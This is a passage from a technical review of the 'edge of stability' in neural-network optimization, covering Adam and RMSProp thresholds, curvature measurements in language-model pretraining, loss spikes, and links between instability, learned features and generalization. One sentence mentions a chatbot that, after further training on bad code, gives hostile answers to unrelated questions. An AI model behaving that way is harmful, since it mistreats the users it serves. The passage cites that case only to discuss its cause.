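At the usual β₁ = 0.9 this is 38/η. AdamW, the version most common in language-model training, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay). *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) shows that weight decay replaces 2/η in the formula with 2/η − γ, where γ is the decay strength. The correction is negligible at typical settings. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, it changes that term from 2,000 to 1,999.9.

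Cohen and others found in 2022 that full-batch Adam brings the preconditioned sharpness to this threshold, much as gradient descent brings the ordinary sharpness to 2/η. The derivation treats v as fixed, which is reasonable over short periods if β₂ is close to 1.

#### Adaptation as a second safeguard

Above the threshold, gradient descent diverges on a quadratic loss, but an adaptive optimizer can stay bounded. *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (Loh, Mireles-James and colleagues, 2026) proves this for RMSProp, which is essentially Adam with β₁ = 0. On quadratic losses, the weights always end up in a region around the minimum whose width is proportional to the learning rate η. A growing oscillation produces larger gradients, which increase v, the running average of squared gradients, and a larger v shortens the steps. Since v is always at least (1 − β₂)g², where g is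 the current gradient, no weight can move by more than η/√(1 − β₂) in one step, which is 10η for β₂ = 0.99.

The minimum is stable only for learning rates below 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. Because ε is typically around 10⁻⁸, almost any practical learning rate exceeds this limit. Orbits of period two exist if and only if the learning rate is above the limit. Loh and colleagues found that at higher learning rates these orbits could lose stability through Neimark–Sacker bifurcations, after which the motion followed closed curves and in some cases became chaotic. RMSProp thus has a safeguard that, unlike self-stabilization, does not depend on third derivatives.

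#### Offsets that depend on the optimizer

The predicted thresholds are exact for a quadratic loss and a fixed preconditioner, but real runs can settle at other values. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a five-layer tanh network on CIFAR-10 with 13 full-batch optimizers at five learning rates each. They divided the sharpness (preconditioned where appropriate) by the predicted threshold and took the median ratio over the part of training spent near or above the threshold.

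| Optimizer | Sharpness divided by predicted threshold |
|---|---|
| Polyak momentum | 0.95 |
| Adam | 0.96 |
| AdamW | 0.97 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.90 to 1.62, rising with the learning rate |
| A momentum method with two running averages | up to 2.65 |
| AdaGrad | up to 21.07 |

AdaGrad divides by an accumulated sum of squared gradients, which never decays. The ratio was 21.07 at AdaGrad's highest learning rate, 0.1, and 1.42 at 0.01.

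Lee and Lee attribute the offsets to steps that do not follow the sharpest direction, as in the one-block transformer. They propose measuring the curvature along the step, scaled so that a value of 1 means the curvature cancels all the decrease in loss that the slope alone would give. By that measure, the median for every optimizer stays below or close to 1. This agreement is partly a result of how the measure is defined, since it is close to 1 whenever the loss changes much less than the slope alone would predict. For language models, the more useful result is that Adam's threshold was accurate to within about 4% at the median, at least in one small network trained with full batches.

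### Measuring curvature in language models

The largest Hessian eigenvalue is hard to compute for a large model, because each estimate takes many Hessian-vector products and fast attention code often does not support second derivatives. Kalra and colleagues avoid the Hessian by taking the update that the optimizer is about to make and searching for the smallest learning rate ηc at which it would raise the loss. They call 2/ηc the critical sharpness. They double or halve the learning rate to bracket ηc, then narrow the range by bisection, using five or six loss evaluations in total. On a quadratic, the critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian eigenvalues, weighted by how strongly the gradient points along each eigenvector. It can therefore miss curvature that the update does not encounter.

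In GPT-style models trained with AdamW, critical sharpness followed the preconditioned sharpness through most of training. Both stayed near the threshold while the learning rate was constant, with critical sharpness somewhat below it, and both rose once the learning rate began to decay. Kalra and colleagues also found progressive sharpening in the published checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. This extends the evidence to a realistic scale, but rising curvature alone does not show that the model was at its threshold.

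#### Testing checkpoints on a local quadratic

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested directly for the edge at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced every mini-batch loss with its quadratic approximation around the current weights. They then trained on these quadratics for 25 or 50 steps at a range of learning rates, with Adam's preconditioner frozen and the same sequence of batches each time. They defined the critical learning rate as the lowest one at which the weights diverged to a distance of 100,000. They counted a checkpoint as being at the edge if its critical learning rate was within 10% of the one used in training.

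This test needs a correction for negative curvature, because a quadratic approximation with a negative eigenvalue diverges at every learning rate. Cai and colleagues define the edge of convexity as the state where the most negative eigenvalue is at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one, and they found it throughout pretraining. Real training does not diverge, so here too the terms that the quadratic leaves out must matter.

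To isolate instability caused by the learning rate, they added a penalty just strong enough to cancel the most negative eigenvalue. Without the penalty, the sharp transition between bounded and exploding runs disappeared. The penalty raises all curvatures slightly. If the most negative eigenvalue is a tenth the size of the largest positive one, the penalty can shift the estimated critical learning rate by roughly 10%, which is as large as the margin for counting a checkpoint as being at the edge.

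Training was often at the edge of stability, but far from always. In a set of runs with three model sizes, 54 of the 90 checkpoints at the three lowest peak learning rates were at the edge. At the three highest, 12 of 90 were, mostly because the training rate was well above the critical rate. At a peak rate of 0.04, the critical rate was on average a tenth of the training rate. Those runs did not diverge, but they ended with a higher loss.

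Training also left the edge after large cuts in the learning rate. When Cai and colleagues cut a peak rate of 0.002 to 60%, 45% or 30% of its value, no later checkpoint was at the edge. After a cut to 70%, training was back at the edge at 26 of 36 checkpoints for a peak rate of 0.008, at 7 for 0.004 and at none for 0.0005. In the original full-batch experiments, the sharpness climbed to the new threshold after a cut, but in these language models it often did not climb far enough in the remaining training time.

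Batch size had a similar effect. In the 43-million-parameter model, checkpoints stayed close to the edge for most of training with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences. With batches of 256, none of the tested learning rates made the simulations explode from step 3,600 onward. Across five datasets, the batch size at which the edge appeared had a correlation of 0.95 with the critical batch size, which Cai and colleagues define as the largest batch size that gives a final loss within 0.3% of the best. With only five data points, the correlation is suggestive at most.

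### How long a local quadratic stays accurate

Meterez and colleagues view quadratic approximations more favorably and reach a different conclusion about small batches. They trained a Transformer with 150 million non-embedding parameters on 3 billion tokens, using batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. At intervals of one-tenth of the training run, they replaced the model with a local approximation and trained the approximation for the next tenth, keeping the optimizer and schedule unchanged.

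They used two approximations. The linearized model treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights but keeps the cross-entropy loss. The quadratic model also approximates the loss to second order. Its curvature matrix, called the Gauss–Newton matrix, is the part of the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues, so the model cannot diverge in the way Cai and colleagues describe. The table gives the percentage of the total training budget over which each approximation predicted the decrease in loss to within 10%. The maximum value in the table is 10%.

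| Batch size | Approximation | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearized | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linearized | 1.0 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearized | 2.3 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 1.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

Late in training, the quadratic model was accurate for up to a tenth of the run, but around the midpoint it failed almost immediately with small batches. The learning rate in these runs decayed along a cosine curve, so the model was accurate for longer when the learning rate was low. With a constant learning rate, the approximations tracked training very poorly, and Meterez and colleagues suspect that the edge of stability is the reason. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that training leaves the edge once the learning rate falls far enough. Meterez and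 colleagues also compared running averages of the weights, which helped by smoothing out the oscillation.

#### A noise-dominated edge

To test stability, Meterez and colleagues started from averaged weights, froze the preconditioner and trained on the quadratic model for a tenth of the token budget. They varied the learning rate and batch size by factors between ¼ and 4, with ten random orderings of the data, and recorded which runs diverged.

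At training batch sizes of 1 and 64, the boundary between stable and unstable runs followed a line of constant η/B. At 1,024, it was a maximum learning rate that did not depend on batch size. These are the two limits of the condition for one weight, so small-batch training appears to sit at an edge set by noise, and large-batch training at the deterministic edge. Halving the learning rate made every tested checkpoint stable. Meterez and colleagues conclude that training mostly takes place within a factor of two of the edge, regardless of batch size. In some cases, a run was stable while one with half the learning rate and half the batch size was not, which mean-square stability does not allow. The criterion for typical runs may therefore describe language models better.

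#### What would settle the disagreement

The studies differ in several ways that could explain their results for small batches:

| | Cai and colleagues | Meterez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Settings varied | Learning rate | Learning rate and batch size |
| Length of each test | 25 or 50 steps | A tenth of the token budget |
| Negative curvature | Canceled by a penalty | Left out of the model |
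| Margin for being at the edge | 10% | A factor of two |

Meterez and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of the other study, object to the short tests. In 50 steps, a displacement of size 1 reaches 100,000 only if it grows by at least 26% per step. A deterministic instability can easily grow that fast. With momentum of 0.9, a learning rate 10% above the full-batch limit gives about 77% growth per step. Instability caused by noise may grow much more slowly. At 1% per step, a displacement grows by a factor of 1.6 in 50 steps, but by more than 10¹⁹ in the roughly 4,600 steps that a tenth of the budget allows at a batch size of 64.

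Using the same margin to define closeness to the edge could also resolve some of the disagreement without new data. A checkpoint whose critical learning rate is 1.4 times the training rate, for example, is near the edge by the looser standard but not by the stricter one.

A decisive experiment would run both kinds of test on the checkpoints where Cai and colleagues found no edge. The tests would use the same number of tokens, the same momentum and a fine grid of learning rates and batch sizes. If training diverges in the longer tests close to the original settings, and a larger batch at the same learning rate prevents it, then small-batch training is at an edge that the short tests missed. If training stays bounded in the longer tests, the edge does disappear.

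Long tests hold the curvature fixed for a tenth of training, but the real model's curvature can change in that time, so a slow instability might never develop in practice. One could check this by halving the batch size midway through an actual run, as Andreyev and Beneventano did with image networks, and watching for a spike in the loss.

### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss that later subsides. Spikes occur with Adam in models of all sizes, and direct measurements have linked some of them to the stability threshold.

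*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces these spikes to v, the running average of squared gradients. While the gradient is small, v decays, and the preconditioned sharpness rises even if the Hessian stays the same. Once the preconditioned sharpness passes the stability threshold, the parameters oscillate more and more widely, and the gradient grows. This should increase v and shorten the steps, but v responds slowly. With β₂ = 0.999, a gradient has to be about 32 times as large as √v to double v in a single step. The oscillation keeps growing until v catches up, which causes the loss to spike.

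The mechanism works even for the loss ½θ², whose curvature is always 1. As θ shrinks, the effective learning rate η/√v rises, and Bai and colleagues found that the loss spiked when this ratio reached about 38, whatever the value of η. In larger networks, including Transformers, sustained excursions above the threshold produced spikes, while short ones produced ordinary oscillation. The curvature along the gradient predicted spikes better than the largest eigenvalue did. Lowering β₂ reduced the spikes, as expected if the delay causes them. At β₂ = 0.95, a gradient of about 4.6 times √v doubles v in one step.

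Spikes can occur without a preconditioner, as Andreyev and Beneventano observed under plain SGD. When batch sharpness is otherwise near 2/η, a run of unusually sharp mini-batches can push the weights past the stability limit.

#### Other causes

A rare token can cause a spike in one step, without any growing oscillation. If a token does not appear for a long time, the gradients of its embedding are zero and the corresponding entries of v decay toward zero. When the token returns, Adam divides its gradient by a number close to zero. Meterez and colleagues describe this effect and note that rarely active neurons can also produce it. Before they removed the most extreme 1% of sequences from their stability tests, nearly all settings diverged after a single outsized step. Cai and colleagues also filtered out sequences with rare tokens. Because both studies removed a known source of spikes before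 examining the edge of stability, their results cannot show what share of the spikes in real pretraining comes from crossing the threshold.

Bai and colleagues cite two earlier reports from large models. Molybog and others found in 2023 that gradients and the averages of their squares can fall almost to zero in the early layers, after which one large gradient sets off a spike, much as in the rare-token effect. Chowdhery and others reported in the same year that restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping the batches around the spike could mitigate the spikes. This suggests that the data contribute, but it is also compatible with a threshold crossing, since a sharp batch does the most harm when the model is already near the threshold.

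#### What warmup and clipping do

Warmup raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, which lowers the stability threshold. For Adam with β₁ = 0.9, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowers the threshold from 380,000 to 38,000. In Kalra and colleagues' language models, the preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup as the threshold came down. This agrees with Damian and colleagues' suggestion that warmup gives self-stabilization time to act, but it does not show what would have happened without warmup.

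Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a chosen cap C. It doesn't change the instability threshold, because a small oscillation produces gradients below the cap and grows as usual. For gradient descent along one direction of a quadratic loss, a clipped step has length ηC, so an oscillation above the threshold stops growing once it spans about that distance. Clipping can therefore prevent divergence and give the curvature time to fall. It also limits the damage from a single extreme batch. Clipping is less effective with Adam, because the clipped gradient is still divided by √v, and a weight with a tiny v can still take a large step.

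## How the edge of stability affects what a network learns

The edge of stability changes the path of the weights, but it may not change what the network learns, because different weights can give the same outputs. For example, in the network with two weights u and v and a target of 4, u = v = 2 and u = 8, v = 0.5 define the same function, but the sharpness is 8 for the first pair and about 64 for the second.

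There is good evidence, mostly from small networks, that the threshold affects the function a network learns. At the edge, a network learns some training examples faster and others more slowly. In one simplified model, the network learns a useful type of neuron only if the learning rate exceeds the threshold.

### Which examples gain at the edge

In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers to tell automobiles from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent and squared error. When the sharpness first reached the threshold of 200, they split the run into two branches. In one, they kept the learning rate at 0.01, and the network stayed at the edge of stability. In the other, they halved the learning rate, which raised the threshold to 400 and allowed the sharpness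 to rise to that level.

The branches were compared at equal training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate), so halving the learning rate should not by itself make them differ.

The researchers tracked 200 training examples in four groups of 50. They used each class's average image, or centroid, as the reference for what is typical.

| Group | Examples | Loss fell faster |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers | Images close to their class's average, with correct labels | After leaving the edge |
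| Boundary points | Images whose nearest neighbors are split between the classes | After leaving the edge |
| Input-outliers | Typical images moved far away from the other class, with correct labels | At the edge |
| Output-outliers | Typical images with the wrong label | At the edge |

These are medians over five random seeds. The gain for output-outliers means the network memorized wrong labels faster, which is not an improvement in the usual sense.

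Self-stabilization explains why the groups fare differently, because it adds the push −(α/β)∇λ to the average step, where α measures progressive sharpening and β is ‖∇λ‖². Let ℓₖ be the average loss of group k and τ the training time since the split. In the analysis by Kwag and colleagues, the gap between the branches soon after the split is then

ℓₖ after leaving − ℓₖ at the edge ≈ (α/β) (∇ℓₖ · ∇λ) τ

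Their version has another term for the slower progress of the branch with the halved learning rate. This term disappears when each branch is measured in its own training time. A group benefits from training at the edge of stability if the movement that lowers the sharpness also lowers the group's loss.

Averaged over the whole training set, ∇ℓₖ becomes ∇L, and the right-hand side becomes −α²τ/β. This is negative, so the edge slows learning on average per unit of training time, and some examples must lose if others gain. (The branch at the edge still covers twice as much training time per step.)

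#### Testing the explanation

To see which group was driving the instability, Kwag and colleagues measured how closely each group's gradient aligned with the sharpest direction. They used the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for perfect alignment and 0 for a right angle. For input-outliers, this value came close to 1 as the sharpness reached the threshold, while for boundary points it stayed below 0.2. At the edge, the input-outliers' alignment then fell as the network fit them, and the sharpest direction turned toward the boundary points. In the other branch, the alignment stayed high until the sharpness reached 400.

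Examples far from their class average gain only if they are unusual in the same way, so that their gradients add up. The original setup moved all the input-outliers of a class in the same direction. As a control, the researchers moved each one equally far in its own random direction. The median distance from the class average hardly changed (70.3 instead of 69.4), but the alignment collapsed and the advantage largely disappeared.

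The gradients also have to stay large. Under cross-entropy, an example's gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident about it. When Kwag and colleagues switched to this loss, the gradients of the input-outliers still pointed along the sharpest direction but became too small to matter. Only the mislabeled examples benefited from training at the edge of stability, because the network kept getting them wrong and their gradients stayed large.

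The input-outliers were artificial, so the researchers also checked the ordinary training images. During progressive sharpening, the rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its alignment with the sharpest direction was −0.11. At the edge it rose to 0.39, and later in training it turned negative. The positive correlation at the edge suggests that unusual natural images also contribute more to the instability, but it does not measure whether the network learns them faster.

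The trade-off also appeared in a convolutional network and a small ResNet, though in the ResNet the mislabeled examples gained most. The trade-off weakened with more classes. On small ImageNet images with two or three classes, training at the edge helped input-outliers and hurt every other group. With five or ten classes, every group did better after training left the edge. Kwag and colleagues give two reasons: several sharp directions compete when there are many classes, and the network has already fit most input-outliers by the time it reaches the edge. This is a serious limitation, since most networks used in practice have far more than three outputs.

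### Opposing signals in the data

Unlike Kwag and colleagues, who defined their groups in advance, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) found theirs during training. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and, after each step, looked for the images whose loss had risen or fallen the most.

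These images came in paired groups that share a prominent feature but have different labels. Blue sky, for example, appears behind both planes and birds, and both cars and trucks can have wheels and headlights. In text, a colon may come before "the" or before a new line. Rosenfeld and Risteski call such features opposing signals, because a step that lowers the loss on one group raises it on the other.

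In the sky example, suppose that moving the weights in a certain direction strengthens the link between sky and "plane". Early in training, the network settles where it predicts each class about as often as that class appears with sky. Further training amplifies the network's features, so the same small movement changes its predictions more, which raises the sharpness. Once the sharpness passes the threshold, successive steps alternately make the network more and less likely to classify each sky image as a plane. These images are a small part of the data, so the total loss may not show the swings until they are large enough to cause a spike.

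Rosenfeld and Risteski tested this account by feeding a plain sky-colored image to the ResNet throughout training. The internal features produced by the image grew rapidly in magnitude, the class probabilities began to oscillate, and the features then slowly shrank. When they trained a VGG-11 at a learning rate low enough to approximate gradient flow, there was no oscillation, and the features of opposing signals kept growing. The comparison is direct evidence that instability changes how strongly a network relies on particular features.

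Their explanation is that each swing raises one group's loss and therefore its gradient. The group with the larger gradient is always the one the feature currently harms, so training gradually reduces the feature's influence.

This could help a network generalize if the feature is a shortcut like sky. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) cites opposing signals as a mechanism for reducing reliance on such features. But the same process could also weaken useful features, such as wheels and headlights, which help identify vehicles.

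The evidence that opposing signals *cause* the edge of stability is weaker. Rosenfeld and Risteski present the causal claim as a conjecture, and they sorted the images into groups by eye, without a formal definition of a signal. They prove that sharpness first falls and then rises in a two-layer linear network with a strong opposing signal, but they show the later oscillation only in simulations.

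### Neurons that need a large learning rate

In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result in a much simpler setting. In their model, a network trained below a critical learning rate never learns threshold neurons.

The task is to predict the sign of a weak signal hidden in noise. Each input is a list of d numbers with random Gaussian noise, and one of the numbers also contains a signal of +3 or −3. A ReLU neuron that receives a number x outputs x + b if this sum is positive and zero otherwise, where b is its bias. With b = 0, the neuron passes on every positive noise value. With a negative bias, it responds only when x exceeds −b, which filters out much of the noise. Ahn and colleagues call this a threshold neuron.

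Ahn and colleagues used a network with two neurons for each of the d input numbers, one for positive values and one for negative values. All neurons share the bias b, which starts at zero, and their output weights are a⁺ and a⁻. With d = 200, learning rates of 0.000025 and 0.00025 left the bias almost unchanged. At 0.0025 the bias fell noticeably, while the loss and the output weights oscillated. Test accuracy also rose with the learning rate. All runs had the same training time (learning rate times number of steps), so those at higher rates did not simply get further along the same path.

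#### Why the bias depends on instability

The analysis approximates early training with two variables, b and A = d(a⁺ + a⁻). Let g(b) be the average output of a neuron that receives only noise. The network's average response to noise is then A · g(b), and training pushes it toward zero, either by shrinking A or by making b more negative, which reduces g(b). Shrinking A is much faster because the output weights of all the neurons contribute to A.

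Once A reaches zero, b stops changing, since its gradient is proportional to A. The result therefore depends on whether A can settle at zero. Near that point, each step multiplies A by

1 − ½ηd²g(b)²

At b = 0, g(b)² equals 1/(2π), so this multiplier passes −1 at

η = 8π/d²

which is about 0.00063 for d = 200. Below this rate, A dies out quickly and the final bias is only on the order of 1/d². Above it, A keeps changing sign. Every swing pushes b further down, whichever sign A has, until g(b) is small enough for A to settle. At η = 10π/d², the final bias is below −0.087, and at twice the critical rate it is below −0.26.

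This resembles self-stabilization, because the oscillation moves the weights toward lower curvature. In this model, a more negative bias both lowers the curvature and filters the noise. The mechanism does not guarantee that the flatter solution will also be the more useful one in other tasks.

#### How far the result generalizes

The theorems apply only to the two-variable approximation of the network. The exact critical learning rate also depends on the shared bias, its starting value and the Gaussian noise. Since the bias b can only decrease in the model, a network that started with a suitable negative bias would keep it at any learning rate.

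Ahn and colleagues also saw the bias fall while the loss oscillated in two larger networks, a two-layer network that had to learn which directions carry the signal and a ResNet-18 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. These experiments suggest that the mechanism is not limited to the small model, but they do not show that ordinary networks cannot learn threshold neurons at a low learning rate. Ahn and colleagues leave the full version of their signal-finding task as an open problem.

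### The dispute over sharpness and generalization

Many researchers have suggested that networks at flatter minima generalize better, meaning they perform better on new data, because small differences between the training data and new data would change their loss less. This would also explain why high learning rates often improve test accuracy, since a higher learning rate lowers the sharpness limit of 2/η. Cohen and colleagues do not make this argument and write that they do not know whether sharp solutions differ from others in any important way.

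#### Evidence in favor

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the earlier evidence for a connection between the two. Keskar and others found in 2016 that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test results. Jiang and others later found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization across many small image networks. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the loss at the worst nearby weights instead of the current ones, also often improves test accuracy.

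Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* that, for two-layer networks with a single input, gradient descent can settle stably only at functions whose slope changes by a limited amount in total, in a weighted sense. The limit is roughly 1/η − ½, where η is the learning rate, plus terms for the label noise and the remaining error. A higher learning rate therefore forces the network to learn a smoother function, which cannot follow every noisy label.

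In larger experiments, *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (Wang and Roberts, 2024) found that higher learning rates improved generalization only once they exceeded the stability threshold. The benefit lasted even if the learning rate was lowered later in training. In some cases, how far the Hessian's eigenvectors had rotated during instabilities predicted generalization better than sharpness did.

#### Evidence against

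The oldest objection is that one can change a network's sharpness without changing its function, as in the network with weights u and v. Dinh and others showed in 2017 that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make it arbitrarily sharp. A sharp solution can therefore generalize well, but training might never reach such artificial weights.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, avoided this problem by using only solutions that training reached. They trained a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 at many learning rates, with batches of either 100 or 5,000 images. Higher rates lowered the sharpness at both batch sizes, and with the large batches it ended close to 2/η. Test accuracy kept improving with the learning rate for small batches but leveled off for large ones. Even at similar sharpness, small-batch runs often had much higher accuracy than large-batch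 runs. SAM also lowered the sharpness at both batch sizes but improved accuracy only with small batches.

The plateau is compatible with Wang and Roberts' result if the benefit appears just past the threshold and then stops growing. But sharpness keeps falling as the learning rate rises, so lower sharpness cannot fully explain the benefit.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested measures of sharpness that rescaling does not affect. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Across their experiments, which also included fine-tuned image and language models, sharpness mostly reflected training settings such as the learning rate. Sharper models did better in several cases on data that differed from the training set.

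*Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) provides a clear counterexample. Kamber and Parhi trained linear recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary of it. Under their conditions, all the best solutions compute the same function on sequences up to the training length and differ only on longer ones. Runs that reached the edge of stability ended at flatter minima but predicted longer sequences worse than runs at lower learning rates. Among the runs at the edge, higher learning rates made these predictions even worse.

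Whether flatness implies generalization also depends on the loss. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) constructs arbitrarily flat solutions under logistic loss for any choice of labels, including random ones. But gradient descent did not converge to these solutions in the paper's experiments, and under further assumptions flatness does imply generalization in parts of the input range.

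SAM can also produce flat solutions that have only memorized the training data. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) reports this for small transformers learning modular arithmetic.

#### What could explain both

A high learning rate restricts which solutions gradient descent can settle at. Whether this helps the network generalize depends on the task, the loss and the data. Overall, the evidence does not support the claim that lower sharpness generally causes better generalization.

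Kwag and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on which examples dominate the sharpest direction. In their test on cat and dog images, the boundary points were farther from their class averages than the input-outliers and gained most from the edge. The network that stayed at the edge was then more resistant to small, deliberately harmful changes to ambiguous test images than the one that left it. When the researchers moved the input-outliers much farther away, the outliers dominated instead, and the network that stayed at the edge was less resistant. These results fit the explanation, but each comes from a single seed.

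Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, argue that the properties of any single solution may not be enough to explain how well a network generalizes, because an optimizer at the edge can keep moving among many settings of the weights without settling on one. They derive an upper bound on the largest gap between training and test performance across all of these settings. The bound depends on how the optimizer stretches and shrinks small deviations in every direction, and therefore on all the Hessian eigenvalues.

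### Gradual and abrupt changes in what is learned

None of these results shows a sudden and lasting change in what a network does during a single run. The critical learning rate for threshold neurons marks a difference between runs trained at different rates. Within a run above that rate, the bias decreases over many small steps. The bias that the theorem guarantees is also close to zero just above the critical rate, and it moves continuously away from zero as the learning rate increases. Wang and Roberts' transition is likewise a difference between runs at different rates.

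In Kwag and colleagues' experiment, the groups' losses grew further apart after the split. But when the researchers split a run well after it had reached the edge, the branches had similar results. In a smaller test with two-dimensional data, two neurons came to respond almost only to input-outliers before the sharpness reached the threshold. After the sharpness crossed it, the loss on those outliers varied over three orders of magnitude, while the loss on most other examples changed by about a factor of two. The instability thus strongly disturbed performance on examples the network had already learned.

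Opposing signals cause abrupt changes in predictions. For example, the probability a network assigns to "plane" for a sky image can jump from one step to the next. The following step largely reverses the jump, but the sky feature slowly weakens, and this effect lasts.

Loss spikes are the most plausible source of abrupt learning. *Catapults in SGD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that the spikes in SGD are catapults, in which the optimizer jumps to a flatter region. The researchers measured which input directions a network is sensitive to and found that catapults brought these closer to the directions that matter for the true answer. Smaller batches produced more catapults and better test performance. These results link spikes to better features, but they do not show that a new ability appears at any single spike.

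## Does optimizer instability explain sudden changes in behavior?

Networks sometimes change abruptly during training. Accuracy on new examples jumps after a long plateau, a new skill appears, or a chatbot in further training on bad code starts giving hostile answers to unrelated questions. Since training also has an instability with a known threshold, one might expect the instability to explain the jumps. The argument goes as follows:

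1. Training is an iterated map, which turns the current weights into the next ones.
2. This map loses stability at a threshold that one can compute, such as 2/η for gradient descent.
3. Bifurcation theory therefore applies to training.
4. A network's behavior depends on its weights.
5. Sudden changes in behavior are therefore bifurcations of the same kind.

The first four statements are true, although the third needs qualification because the sharpness changes during training. The fifth does not follow from them. The weights can change a lot while the network's function stays the same, as in the two-weight network. Behavior can also change suddenly while the weights change smoothly. For example, a model that gives its highest-scoring answer switches answers when another answer's score overtakes the top one, even if both scores change slowly.

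The phrase "of the same kind" could also refer to any of several systems. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* distinguishes three iterated maps in a language model, which run over its layers, over training steps and over generated tokens. Each can have its own bifurcations, and an instability in the training map does not imply one in the other two. The paper lists several abrupt transitions in training alongside the edge of stability, but it does not count a spike in the loss as a bifurcation unless there is evidence that some parameter passed a stability limit.

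### What oscillates and what would have to change

At the edge of stability, the weights swing along a few sharp directions, reversing at almost every step. To first order, each swing undoes the previous swing's effect on the network's outputs. Only slower effects accumulate, such as the push toward lower sharpness.

Unlike an oscillation, a new skill or goal appears once and stays, so testing the model's behavior at two consecutive steps may distinguish them with little compute. If the oscillation produced the change, the behavior should alternate between odd and even steps, as the predicted classes of sky images did in Rosenfeld and Risteski's experiment. A change present at both steps is either a slow effect of the oscillation or unrelated to it.

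The sharpness also measures only the curvature of the training loss. If moving the weights in some direction changes only a model's answers to questions the training data don't cover, the training loss has no curvature along that direction, and the optimizer cannot become unstable along it at any learning rate. In practice the same weights affect both kinds of answers, so an instability in the training loss can also change other behavior. But one has to show this effect separately, because the threshold contains no information about it.

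### Removing the finite step

The stability threshold of 2/η rises without limit as η shrinks, so gradient flow has no edge of stability. To test whether a sudden change depends on the instability, one can repeat the run at smaller and smaller learning rates and compare the runs at equal training time, τ = ηt. If the change still happens at about the same τ in runs whose sharpness stays below the threshold throughout, it does not require the instability.

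The two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 4)² gives an example. Suppose that both weights start at 0.001, close to the saddle at zero. Under gradient flow, the output is approximately

uv = 4 / (1 + 4,000,000 · e^(−8τ))

It stays near zero for most of the run and then climbs from 10% to 90% of the target between τ = 1.63 and τ = 2.17. Gradient descent takes about 55 steps for the climb at η = 0.01 and about 550 at η = 0.001. The change looks sudden in both runs and comes at nearly the same training time. The sharpness never exceeds 8, far below the instability thresholds of 200 and 2,000.

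This is an escape from a saddle. The multiplier along the escape direction is 1 + 4η, which is above 1 at every learning rate, so nothing crosses a stability limit when the output jumps. The length of the plateau depends on the starting weights. Making them ten times smaller delays the climb by 0.58 in τ, whatever the learning rate.

The test is harder to carry out in a real network:

- A moderate cut in the learning rate is not enough, because progressive sharpening can carry the network to the new threshold. One has to measure the sharpness and confirm that it stays below.
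- Adam averages gradients over a fixed number of steps. With a smaller η these averages cover less training time, so a fair comparison also has to lengthen them.
- Mini-batch noise has less effect at a small η too. If the change disappears, noise may have caused it. Larger batches at the original learning rate can separate the two explanations.

The result is therefore more informative if the change persists than if it disappears. If it disappears, the cause could be the instability or anything else that depends on the step size.

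### What a bifurcation claim needs

Four pieces of evidence together would justify calling a change in training a bifurcation:

- **A named parameter:** the claim identifies the dynamical system and the quantity that moves it across a threshold.
- **A measured multiplier:** a multiplier of that system reaches size 1 when the change begins.
- **A prediction made in advance:** the threshold comes from a calculation, before anyone looks at when the change happened.
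- **An onset that moves as predicted:** changing the parameter shifts the change by the calculated amount.

The edge of stability meets all four criteria. The parameter is ηλ, the learning rate times the sharpness. The multiplier 1 − ηλ passes −1, and the threshold follows from the learning rate alone. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate, the sharpness rose to the new threshold, and a linear model predicted the exit points in Itin's controlled sweeps. This evidence all concerns the weights along the sharpest direction, so a sudden change in behavior has to meet the criteria separately.

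### Grokking

A network groks when it fits its training examples early, performs poorly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly gets better at them. Power and others reported this in 2022 for small algorithmic tasks. A common example is addition modulo a prime, where the network is trained on only some of the possible pairs of numbers.

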